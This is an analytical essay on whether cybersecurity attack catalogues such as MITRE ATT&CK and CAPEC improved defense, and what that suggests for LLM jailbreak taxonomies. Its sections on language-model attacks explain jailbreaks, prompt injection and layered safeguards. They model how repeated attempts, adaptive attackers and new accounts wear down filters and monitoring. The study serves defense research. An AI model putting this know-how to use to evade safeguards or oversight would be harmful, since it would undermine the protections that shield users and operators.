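# Attack catalogues in cybersecurity, the evidence that they improved defense, and what it predicts for LLM jailbreak taxonomies

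## What attack catalogues are and how one could tell that they help

An attack catalogue is a maintained, structured list of methods for attacking computer systems. Each entry has a name, an identifier and a description, and usually some advice on prevention or detection. Security teams use these lists to plan defenses, write tests, label alerts and compare products before buying. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, which covers what intruders do in the networks they break into. Similar lists now exist for attacks on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. MITRE modeled one such list, ATLAS, on ATT&CK.

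A shared vocabulary is convenient, but it does not necessarily make computer systems harder to attack. People now listing attacks on language models have reason to ask whether the cybersecurity catalogues did, because those catalogues are the closest precedent and have been in use for many years.

### Four kinds of catalogue and one break-in

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, started or helped to start the four main catalogues. They differ in what a single entry stands for, as one intrusion shows. In late May 2023, a criminal group called CL0P began breaking into MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send files, according to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The group used SQL injection, which means it entered commands in SQL, the language in which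 programs query databases, where MOVEit expected ordinary data.

| Catalogue | What one entry stands for | Entry for the MOVEit break-in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One flaw in a particular product | CVE-2023-34362 |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of mistake that can lead to such flaws | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) | A general method of exploiting weaknesses | CAPEC-66, SQL Injection |
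| ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques & Common Knowledge) | A kind of behavior seen in real intrusions | T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application |

The CVE List appeared on the web in 1999, as Beardsley recounts in *An inside look at what makes the CVE Program tick*, and the CVE Program now has more than 400 partner organizations. Each entry covers a single flaw. For example, NIST's record *CVE-2023-34362* lists the affected versions of MOVEit Transfer. Administrators need that list to know which copies to patch, but it doesn't help them protect other products.

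CWE catalogues the general types of weakness that individual flaws belong to. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under CWE-89. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes a program that builds a database command partly from outside input without neutralizing the characters that have a special meaning in the command, so the database can treat the input as part of the command. The entry's remedies include parameterized queries, which automatically keep command and data separate. Such a recorded link, from an attack or a weakness to the defenses that should prevent or detect it, is called a mitigation mapping.

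MITRE's *CAPEC-66* describes SQL injection from the attacker's side. It divides the attack into phases (survey the application, find an input that reaches the database, experiment, exploit) and rates the skill required as low. ATT&CK is much coarser here. CISA filed the break-in under technique T1190, and MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) gives that technique no subdivisions, so SQL injection shares an entry with other ways of exploiting internet-facing programs. ATT&CK is more detailed about what happens next. CL0P installed a web shell, a small program for sending commands to the server, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities CVE-2023-34362* links the flaw to separate techniques for creating accounts and collecting data. Granularity, or how finely a catalogue divides attacks into entries, can vary a good deal within one catalogue.

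Some links between the four are missing. AKAOMA's *CAPEC-66 SQL Injection*, a third-party copy of the CAPEC entry, lists CWE-89 as a related weakness, but its mappings to other taxonomies lead to two lists of web attacks and not to ATT&CK. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* says that CAPEC and ATT&CK refer to each other only "when appropriate". An analyst who wants to get from the MOVEit flaw to ATT&CK needs someone to have mapped the flaw directly, as CISA and the Center did.

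### The origins of CAPEC and ATT&CK

CAPEC came out of a concern that programmers knew too little about how software is attacked. *Attack Patterns as a Knowledge Resource for Building Secure Software* (Barnum and Sethi, 2007) argued that attackers had spent decades learning how to exploit software, while programmers thought in terms of features and functions. It also argued that the profession had made things worse by keeping exploits quiet, for fear that teaching them would produce more attackers. The paper's remedy was the attack pattern, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as a description of the approaches that adversaries commonly take to exploit known weaknesses. The idea adapts the design pattern, a reusable solution to a recurring problem in software design, by treating the attacker's objective as the problem and the attack as the solution.

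Greg Hoglund and Gary McGraw described 48 attack patterns in a 2004 book, but no independent body collected and published them. The cybersecurity division of the US Department of Homeland Security, the company Cigital and MITRE then did so, publishing CAPEC in March 2007 with 101 patterns, according to Engebretson, Pauli and Streff, in *Abstracting Parent Mitigations from the CAPEC Attack Pattern Dictionary*. In their slides *Understanding How They Attack Your Weaknesses*, Martin and Barnum (2011) counted 386 entries in CAPEC, some of them stubs. They hoped that developers would use the catalogue at every stage, from writing requirements to testing. In another version of the slides, Barnum proposed CAPEC as a "measuring stick" for comparing testing tools and defense tools, and MITRE lists compliance analysis among its uses.

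ATT&CK began as a tool for an experiment. From 2010, MITRE let researchers use a live part of its own corporate network to study intrusions. One team imitated known intruders who were assumed to have already got in, and another tried to detect them. The main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behavior (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). MITRE needed a list of that behavior, so it drew up the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks. It released ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The current edition for company networks has 227 techniques under 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The entries come mostly from public incident reports, with some from research by red teams, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission.

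MITRE still recommends CAPEC to people who build and test applications or train developers. It recommends ATT&CK to people who defend networks, who can use it to compare their defensive capabilities, hunt for intruders and rehearse the methods of particular attacker groups.

### Tactics, techniques, procedures and detection rules

ATT&CK sorts behavior by level of detail. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of the intrusion, a technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of the method. A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out the method.

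Strom and colleagues give an example about stolen passwords. The tactic is Credential Access, meaning the intruder wants login details. One technique is OS Credential Dumping, copying them out of the operating system. A sub-technique is to read them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure would be the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into that process and scrape its memory. This procedure matches three entries (PowerShell, process injection and LSASS memory), so an analyst has to decide which labels to give it.

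Defenders often see these entries as labels on detection rules. Security software uses these rules to search records of activity on a company's machines, and raises an alert when something matches. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues reproduce a rule for the product Carbon Black that looks for a Windows utility being used to erase logs and excludes some common legitimate uses. The rule is tagged with the technique Indicator Removal.

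Tags like this make it easy to compute technique coverage, the share of catalogued techniques for which a defender has at least one detection rule, test or defense. Implementation coverage is a stricter measure, the share of the known ways of carrying out one technique that the defender's rules can observe. Strom and colleagues illustrate the difference with ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. A defender who records every use of ipconfig would still miss an intruder who got the same details through PowerShell.

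### Attacks on language models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its safeguards should have prevented, such as help with building a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page or email, that redirects the model against the wishes of its user or operator. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but is often the victim of a prompt injection.

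Prompt injection resembles SQL injection because in both cases a system treats data as a command. In SQL, parameterized queries keep commands and data separate by design. But a language model processes its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and there is no equally dependable way to separate them.

Developers therefore defend models in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They add filters, often smaller models, that check the user's input before the main model answers and the answer before the user sees it. They also monitor accounts for signs of misuse across many conversations and suspend the customers responsible. Account monitoring is slower than a filter, but it can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions.

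Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that get past the safeguards or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt does. The two can differ widely, because an attacker who first succeeds on the tenth attempt has a success rate of only 10% per attempt but has still obtained the answer. The result also depends heavily on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know or probe the defense and change their method in response. A fixed list of test prompts cannot do this.

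### What would count as evidence

The claim that catalogues improved defense combines four claims. The first is that people adopt the catalogue. The second is that it leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as writing a rule, changing a setting or dropping a product. The third is that these changes make their systems stop or detect more attacks. The fourth is that harm falls as a result, in the form of fewer break-ins, less stolen data or smaller losses. A later claim can be false even when the earlier ones are true, so evidence for an early claim is weak evidence for a later one.

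Adoption is the easiest to establish. Surveys, product labels and official advisories are enough to show it. CISA's account of MOVEit, which includes tables of ATT&CK numbers, is a small piece of such evidence. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors that appealed to ATT&CK in their advertising, which is good evidence that it is popular.

Showing that a catalogue changed practice requires comparing what people do with it to what they, or similar people, do without it. An experimenter can give the catalogue to only half of the analysts. Company records can also help if they show new rules after adoption. But relabeling can be mistaken for a change in practice. Analysts typically tag rules by hand, so a company can put ATT&CK numbers on its old rules and produce a grid that shows wide coverage without changing its defenses.

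The only way to tell whether a change makes a system more resistant is to attack the system with and without the change and count the attacks that get through. The attacks should include variants that the defender did not prepare for. The test should also count false alarms, because analysts learn to ignore a rule that fires all day.

Harm is the hardest to study, and the first difficulty is that there is no comparison group clearly unaffected by ATT&CK. The catalogue is free and vendors build it into their products, so a company that has never opened it may still be running rules written because of it. Companies that adopt ATT&CK deliberately are also likely to be larger, richer and more attractive to attackers than those that do not, so a plain comparison of losses would mix these differences with the effect of the catalogue.

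Attackers meanwhile change their methods. They can read ATT&CK too. Strom and colleagues suggest that red teams use it to plan operations around the defenses they expect to meet, and criminals can do the same. An attacker who finds one technique blocked may switch to another, or to a less prepared victim. If the attacker switches victims, the ATT&CK adopter's losses fall but total losses stay the same.

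Most of the data are also missing. The vast majority of the incidents that organizations discover never become public, according to Strom and colleagues, and undiscovered incidents go unreported. Better detection can even make a company's defense look worse, because the company records more of the intrusions it suffers.

A single incident like the MOVEit case shows little about whether an attack catalogue helps. Martin and Barnum's slides show that CAPEC included SQL injection in 2011, and twelve years later the same mistake turned up in MOVEit, a widely used commercial product. The evidence in the catalogue's favor would be similar flaws that programmers avoided because they had read about the attack, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

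Catalogues may instead have encouraged checklist testing, which raises the recorded score without raising resistance to attack. The score might be technique coverage, a result in a product evaluation, or the share of listed jailbreaks that a model refuses. For example, in a network where administrators run ipconfig all the time, an alert on every use of the command would count towards technique coverage but flood analysts with false alarms. Strom and colleagues at MITRE warned of this danger early, writing that ATT&CK "is not intended to provide a checklist" and that covering every technique is unrealistic.

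A team that tries forty listed techniques against its own network, fails to detect ten and fixes the causes has raised both its score and its resistance, so working through a list is not in itself checklist testing. But a team that wrote ten useless alerts could get the same score. Telling the two apart requires a separate measurement that the team did not work toward, such as its results against other procedures for the same techniques, attacks that are not on the list, or an adaptive attacker. If the score rises and this second measurement stays flat, the effort improved only the checklist score. If both rise, the catalogue may have helped, but the team might have made the same repairs without it.

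## Theory: why listing attacks could strengthen or distort defense

An attack catalogue could help defenders by passing on expert knowledge, giving them a common vocabulary and pointing them to behavior that attackers can't easily change. But it could also lead defenders to focus on whatever it makes easy to count, and lead attackers to turn to whatever it leaves out.

### Shared knowledge and shared names

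Few organizations employ someone who has investigated many intrusions. A catalogue lets the others learn from people who have. For example, an analyst who has never seen an intruder copy passwords out of a computer's memory can read how intruders do it, which logs reveal it and which settings prevent it.

This probably works better for some readers than for others. *Toward a Theory of Knowledge Reuse* (Markus, 2001) reviewed evidence on the repositories where organizations store what their staff have learned, and distinguished four kinds of user. Shared work producers return to material they wrote themselves. Shared work practitioners use what others in the same line of work have contributed. Expertise-seeking novices want an expert's answer to a problem outside their field, and secondary knowledge miners search the material for patterns. Attack catalogues have all four. The MITRE teams who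 wrote ATT&CK for their own exercises were producers, and detection engineers at other companies are practitioners. A programmer who opens CAPEC to find out how SQL injection works is a novice, and a researcher who counts the most common techniques is a miner.

Different kinds of users need different things from a repository, and Markus found that they often don't get them. The material usually needs extensive reworking before new users can benefit, and the people who produced it rarely have the resources or incentives to rework it well. For example, an engineer who knows what normal activity looks like on a Windows network may be able to turn an ATT&CK entry into a detection rule, but a novice probably can't. Markus suggested using incentives carefully and having intermediaries (people or software) adapt the material for others. Security vendors are intermediaries when they sell ready-made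 rules. Their customers benefit from the catalogue without reading it, but they may never learn what the rules miss.

The catalogue's shared names are useful. Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as a "common taxonomy for both offense and defense". If an incident report gives the ATT&CK number for a technique, another company can search its own detection rules for that number, and its red team can look up a test. Without the number, someone has to work out whether two descriptions refer to the same behavior. ATT&CK also lists the techniques that known groups of attackers have used, so managers can ask how well they would cope with a particular group. These benefits grow with the number of users, which is a case for settling on one catalogue even if it is imperfect. But the benefits depend on people applying the names consistently.

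### The Pyramid of Pain

A separate argument supports cataloguing behavior in particular. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on APT1, a hacking group it linked to the Chinese army, with long lists of technical traces the group had left. Bianco (2013) complained in *The Pyramid of Pain* that "almost no one is using them effectively". Defenders were discussing the group's domain names and paying much less attention to an appendix on the behavior of more than 40 of its tools. Bianco drew a pyramid that ranks traces by how hard they are for an attacker to replace, starting with the easiest.

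| What the defender detects and blocks | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Hash, a fingerprint of a file's exact contents | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP address | Connect from another address |
| Domain name | Register a new one, which may take a day or two to work across the internet |
| Distinctive traces on a network or machine | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it |
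| Tool | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn new behavior |

In a "pass the hash" attack, an intruder logs in with a stolen, scrambled form of a password. A defender at the top of the pyramid might detect this by looking for signs of the login method in Windows logs, so switching to another pass-the-hash program would not help the intruder. Bianco argued that a defender who could do this across many behaviors would force attackers to give up or "reinvent themselves from scratch".

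ATT&CK catalogues attacker behavior, the top of the pyramid. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* argues that defenses built on descriptions of behavior remain useful because those descriptions stay valid when attackers change their addresses and other indicators. The Center is part of MITRE, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning is plausible.

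Bianco gave no measurements of how hard these changes are for attackers. A rule can also be narrower than the catalogue entry it is labeled with. The entry may describe a behavior while the rule looks only for a certain file name, which an attacker can change in seconds. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has therefore developed a way to grade the rules. Analysts place whatever a rule looks for on a grid, where the rows show how hard it is for an attacker to change and the columns show how hard the source of the data is to manipulate. A rule that looks for a file hash goes on the bottom row, whatever its label, because an attacker can change the hash by recompiling the tool with a one-byte difference.

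Moving up the pyramid can also increase false alarms. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, an account of the Center's latest work on the subject, points out that a signal attackers can hardly avoid may also be common in legitimate activity. A rule based on such a signal would be hard to evade but would raise many false alarms. A narrower rule that looks for one suspicious command would raise fewer, but attackers could evade it more easily.

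### Measured and unmeasured work

Suppose a company rewards its security team for technique coverage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

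In a simple version of the model, the worker spends an amount of effort t₁ on a task the employer can measure and t₂ on one the employer can't. The strain on the worker depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Most people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and up to that amount they don't mind how it is split, so they split it as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for t₁, an hour on the measured task pays more than an hour on the other and is no more tiring, so the worker shifts all their effort to it. Total effort goes up, but t₂ falls to zero. If the job is worthless without t₂, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even if t₁ can be measured perfectly.

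For a security team, the measured task might be adding rules for techniques that have none. The unmeasured work would include checking whether existing rules catch variants, reducing false alarms and investigating odd events that match no rule. The model predicts that a team given a large enough bonus for coverage will neglect all the unmeasured work.

That prediction depends on the tasks competing for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general result, in which the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as

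B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is the rate at which extra work on the unmeasured task becomes harder, and C₁₂ is how work on one task affects the difficulty of the other. If work on one task makes the other harder, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller and may be negative. If it makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

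Both cases seem possible in security. An engineer who writes the first rule for a technique may have to start collecting a new kind of log, which makes further rules for that technique easier to write. A coverage target would then also deepen protection. But if the engineer meets the target by copying a weak rule from a public collection, the remaining work gets no easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found in their model that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, with strong incentives only for the first. A company could therefore keep the bonus for a team that writes new rules and pay a separate red team a fixed salary to find ways around them.

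### Goodhart's law and attackers who adapt

Goodhart's law is a broader version of the same concern. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, each with a plausible counterpart in security.

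In regressional Goodhart, the score partly reflects luck. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of twenty products has partly picked the luckiest, and should expect it to do somewhat worse in use. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the normal range breaks down at the extremes. Raising technique coverage from 10% to 40% probably means detecting more attacks, but the last few percent may consist of alerts on everyday commands such as ipconfig. Causal Goodhart includes cases where someone changes the score without affecting the goal, as when a company puts ATT&CK labels on its old rules. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims, such as a vendor who tunes a product to a published test or an attacker who chooses methods that the score doesn't count.

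Relabeling old rules only wastes a little time, but a flood of useless alerts can hide a real intrusion. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, and that optimizing the measure can do harm if such differences are common enough. Nobody seems to know how these differences are distributed for technique coverage, so we can't tell from the theorem which form applies.

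Attackers respond to defenses too. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *Threat Shifting* in its glossary as a change attackers make in their intent or targeting to avoid or overcome the safeguards they perceive. By Bianco's reasoning, defense succeeds by forcing this shift, because the attacker has to abandon a favored method for a harder one. But if some unlisted method is just as easy, the defender has gained nothing. The catalogue makes the defender worse off only if work on listed attacks has displaced protection against unlisted ones, or if attackers have learned something useful from the list.

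### Ten-step intrusions and repeated jailbreaks

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much a defender's success depends on what attackers know and how often they can try. It uses Feffer's idea of an implementation, a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For instance, an intruder can schedule a task on Windows with a command-line program, PowerShell or an XML file, or by editing the registry directly.

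Suppose that an intruder needs ten techniques in succession and that each has eight implementations. The defender has one rule per technique, and each rule detects one implementation. Technique coverage is 100%, while implementation coverage is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. (MITRE has applied this kind of measurement to 144 real rules.)

If the intruder picks an implementation at random at each step, the chance of avoiding detection is 0.875 per step. Over ten steps, the defender catches the intruder at least once with probability 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. That is a good result for ten rules, although 51% of such intruders would get through the first five steps undetected. If the intruder knows the rules and chooses an implementation they don't cover at each step, the defender never catches them.

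The 74% also assumes that the intruder makes each choice independently, but real intruders often have a favorite tool. If the intruder picks one of the eight styles at random and uses it for everything, and all ten rules look for one particular style, the chance of detection drops to 12.5%.

The defender could instead have put eight of the ten rules on one technique and two on another. Technique coverage would fall to 20% and implementation coverage would stay at 12.5%, but the defender would catch every intruder, including those who know the rules, because nobody could complete the ten steps without the fully covered technique. In practice, intruders can often do without a particular technique, and defenders rarely know every implementation. Still, the example shows that a defense can be much better despite much lower technique coverage.

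An attacker usually needs a jailbreak to succeed only once. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Even a much better filter eventually fails under this assumption. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which only 1% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

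Independence is a strong assumption here as well. Suppose a filter always blocks nine-tenths of harmful requests, however the attacker words them, and blocks half of the attempts on the remaining tenth. It also stops 95% of attempts on average, but after 100 tries per request the attacker has answers to only about 10% of the requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a less extreme version of this effect. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. But if enough requests have a very low success rate per attempt, the average success rate over many requests can approach 100% much more slowly, following a power law. An adaptive attacker would succeed sooner than independent attempts would predict, because they learn from each refusal and their later attempts are more likely to work.

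Repeated attempts can also mislead the testers. They often use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applies the same formula to that judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, 100 failures will produce at least one false success about 63% of the time.

The 99.4% figure also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. The next table uses the same filter, which stops 95% of independent attempts, but varies what happens after a failure or how many times the attacker must get past the filter.

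| Situation (illustrative) | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 tries, no penalty for failure | 99.4% |
| One account, which the provider closes at the fifth blocked attempt | 23% |
| Unlimited tries, but monitoring spots one in ten blocked attempts and shuts the attacker out for good | 34% |
| An attack on an AI agent that must pass the filter at three steps in a row, with 100 tries from the start | 1.2% |

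The account ban works only to the extent that new accounts are hard to open. With 20 accounts, the attacker has 100 tries again, and the chance of success returns to 99.4%. If a new account needs only an email address, closing one is like blocking an IP address, which is near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid. A provider that checks customers' identities makes it much harder for a banned attacker to return. Monitoring does better in this example because it excludes the person instead of the account, which in practice means linking the attacker's accounts.

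Attacks on AI agents can look more like intrusions, because a prompt injection might have to make an agent open a file, copy its contents and send them to an outside address, with a check on each action. The 1.2% figure assumes that the checks fail independently and that any failure sends the attacker back to the start. If wording that gets past the filter once always gets past it again, the extra steps add no protection and the attacker's chance of success is 99.4%. If the attacker can instead retry each step 100 times without losing progress, the chance is still about 98%.

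## Controlled experiments with analysts and testers

Several research teams have run small experiments on how catalogues affect the work of analysts, designers and testers. None of the experiments used ATT&CK or CAPEC. They tested other lists of threats, defenses, design flaws and security requirements, so they are better evidence about cataloguing in general than about MITRE's catalogues.

### Risk assessment for a remote control tower

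The most direct test comes from EMFASE, a project within the European air traffic research program SESAR. Its researchers asked people to assess the security of a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch the runway through cameras and other sensors instead of a window. The controllers can therefore work far from the airport and may handle more than one airport. The assessment had to consider both the data and the unattended equipment at the airfield.

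The researchers gave all participants a list of the assets to protect and trained them in SecRAM, a risk assessment method used in air traffic management. Participants then had two days to identify threats and choose security controls to defend against them. Some used a 155-page catalogue from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organization, which lists 32 threats to air traffic systems and links them to controls. Others used a general catalogue from Germany's federal information security office, which lists 621 threats and 1,444 controls on about 2,500 pages. The researchers added an index of about 55 pages to make the general catalogue easier to search.

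The first experiment, in February 2014, involved 18 master's students working in nine pairs. The second involved 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies, each working alone. Of the nine professionals with security knowledge, four worked with a catalogue and five without one. The six without security knowledge all had a catalogue.

Independent industry experts rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Threats and controls that weren't specific to the tower received a 2, while a 5 required significant threats and an effective solution. The researchers didn't score the number of threats, because participants could copy any number of irrelevant ones from the catalogues.

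| Comparison | Size of the groups | Rated quality of the threats and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue and without one | 4 and 5 people | Better with a catalogue (p = 0.02 for threats, 0.03 for controls) |
| Students with the air traffic catalogue and with the general one | 5 and 4 pairs | No measurable difference |
| Non-experts with a catalogue and security experts without one | 6 and 5 people | Inconclusive |

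Only the comparison among security experts sets people with a catalogue against similar people without one, and it favors the catalogue. But it included only nine people. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the catalogue had no effect. With groups of four and five, the lowest p-value an exact two-sided rank test can give is about 0.016, when everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. So p = 0.02 suggests that the two groups barely overlapped. The result is also fragile, because if one expert without a catalogue had outscored all four who had one, the p-value would have been about 0.19. The researchers ran more than a dozen such tests across the two experiments, so one or two low p-values could be due to chance.

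The researchers assigned the student pairs to catalogues at random. They divided the professionals by security knowledge, and they did not describe the further split of the nine security experts as random. If the more capable experts happened to get the catalogues, that alone would produce the same result.

The ratings were also noisy. Three raters judged the work, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The researchers averaged the scores and noted that raters who gave different marks usually described the same shortcomings in their comments. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so it weakens the inconclusive results more than the positive one. The raters also expected more of professionals than of students, so the scores can't be compared across the two experiments. They rated the work of six of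 the 15 professionals as poor, but the work of only one of the nine student pairs.

The students found the air traffic catalogue more useful than the general one (p = 0.02 for threats, 0.01 for controls), but their work with it was not measurably better. That doesn't prove that the two catalogues were equally good. In a separate equivalence test, the researchers could not rule out, at the usual 5% level, a difference in quality larger than 0.7 points on the five-point scale.

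A larger gap in the design is that every student and every professional without security knowledge had a catalogue. The experiments therefore can't show what a catalogue adds for beginners (Markus's expertise-seeking novices), who seem to need one most.

The comparison of non-experts who had a catalogue with experts who didn't was meant to show whether a company short of security specialists could give a catalogue to its own engineers instead. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reported that, among air traffic professionals, non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as experts without them. The later, fuller analysis of the EMFASE experiments found neither a significant difference nor statistical equivalence between the two groups. This more cautious reading is better, because a test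 with six people against five would miss any difference that wasn't very large.

Participants' comments suggest how the catalogues helped. One user of the air traffic catalogue said that finding controls was mechanical once you had identified the threat, because the catalogue linked the two. The general catalogue kept those links in a separate section, and one user complained about having to match threats to controls without a direct link. A professional working without a catalogue saw neighbors get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to the same two or three items. These comments support short catalogues that clearly map threats to controls, though the students' scores don't confirm that such catalogues improve the work.

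De Gramatica and colleagues also found that non-experts worried about finding their way around the catalogues, especially the larger and less specific one, while experts mostly valued the common terminology and the chance to check that they had forgotten nothing. The catalogue helped the four experts who had one, perhaps because they used their own judgment first and then checked the list for anything they had missed, but the experiment didn't test the order in which people worked.

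### Security patterns and design flaws

Software designers have their own catalogues of security patterns, which are well-known solutions to security problems. These catalogues list defenses, unlike CAPEC, which lists attacks. Supporters of security patterns often recommend them to designers without much security expertise.

*Do security patterns really help designers?* (Yskout et al., 2015) tested that recommendation with 32 teams of master's students in a software architecture course. The teams designed a banking system of realistic size, some with security patterns and some without. The researchers detected no difference in the security of the designs or in the teams' productivity, but the teams preferred to work with the patterns.

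Unlike EMFASE, this experiment compared beginners who had a catalogue with beginners who did not, and it had more groups. Its result is some evidence against the idea that a catalogue can substitute for expertise, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit. A list of solutions might also work differently from a list of attacks, because a designer who reads about a solution still has to notice that the system has the problem.

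Better organization of the catalogue seems to help only a little. In an earlier experiment, *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012), 90 master's students used security patterns to harden a software architecture. Annotations on the patterns reduced the number of alternatives the students had to consider, but not the time they spent choosing. Perhaps they spent most of that time working out whether a pattern suited the system, which they had to do with or without annotations.

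In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) compiled a catalogue of security design flaws with guidelines for finding them. They tried it first with master's students and then with doctoral students. Precision (the share of reported flaws that were real), recall (the share of real flaws that the students reported) and productivity were similar in the two groups. That the results could be repeated is encouraging, but they don't show how many flaws either group would have found without the catalogue.

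In both the EMFASE and the banking experiments, people liked a particular aid without doing measurably better work with it. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a catalogue improves security.

### Scripted tests and free exploration

Penetration testers try to find a system's flaws before criminals do. In systematic testing, they write the tests in advance and follow them step by step. In exploratory testing, they try whatever seems promising, guided by experience and what they have just seen. Comparing the two can show whether working through a list finds more flaws than free exploration, and whether it finds different ones.

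Researchers at North Carolina State University have made this comparison on four systems for storing medical records. Austin's *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011) covered OpenEMR (about 278,000 lines of code) and Tolven eCHR (about 467,000). Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) added PatientOS in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied the same methods to OpenMRS (almost four million lines) in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*.

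| System | Scripted tests | Flaws found by scripted tests | Exploratory testing | Flaws found by exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 137 | 63 | 30 hours, team of six | 12 |
| Tolven eCHR | 137 | 37 | 15 hours | 0 |
| PatientOS | 137 | about 37 | 14 hours, one tester | 1 |
| OpenMRS | 131 | 37 | 186 hours, 62 students | 185 |

(Elder and colleagues give the number of exploratory finds in OpenEMR as 8, but Austin lists 12.)

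The scripted tests did far better than the explorers on the first three systems but far worse on the fourth, OpenMRS. Much of the reversal probably comes from the number of people. 62 students each explored OpenMRS alone for three hours, so they had many chances to notice different things. They had also written scripted tests for OpenMRS and run scanners on it earlier in the same course, so their exploration had the benefit of that systematic work.

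These are case studies more than controlled experiments. The researchers did not randomly assign comparable testers to each method, and the systems, test plans and rules for counting flaws all changed between the earlier and later work. The studies therefore can't establish which method is better in general, but they are more informative about what each method finds.

The scripted tests found 100 flaws in OpenEMR and Tolven together, 66 of which were failures to keep a proper record of what users did. Such records matter in a medical system because they can show who looked at a patient's file. But the result also reflects the test plan, in which 58 of the 137 tests, or 42%, concerned logging and auditing, as Elder and colleagues point out. Unchecked input, the kind of mistake behind SQL injection, accounted for only 17 of the 100 flaws, but for 11 of the 12 flaws that the explorers found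 in OpenEMR.

Elder and colleagues based the OpenMRS plan on the Application Security Verification Standard, a list of requirements for web applications from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. Each requirement is linked to a CWE entry. Only 5 of the 131 tests concerned logging. Testers following the plan found three logging flaws, and the explorers found nine others. Someone who saw only the scripted results might have concluded that OpenMRS had few logging flaws, even though few of the tests checked for them.

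The list did cover more kinds of flaw. OWASP ranks the ten most critical kinds of risk to web applications, nine of which were within the scope of the OpenMRS tests. The scripted tests found at least one flaw in all nine. The 62 explorers covered only seven, although they found five times as many flaws. They concentrated on injection, which accounted for 119 of the 185 flaws they found. Most of these were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker plant a script that runs in another user's browser. A student who had found one unprotected form would naturally try the same thing on the next. The scripted tests found only five injection flaws, but they found 13 login and identity flaws, compared with the explorers' 10.

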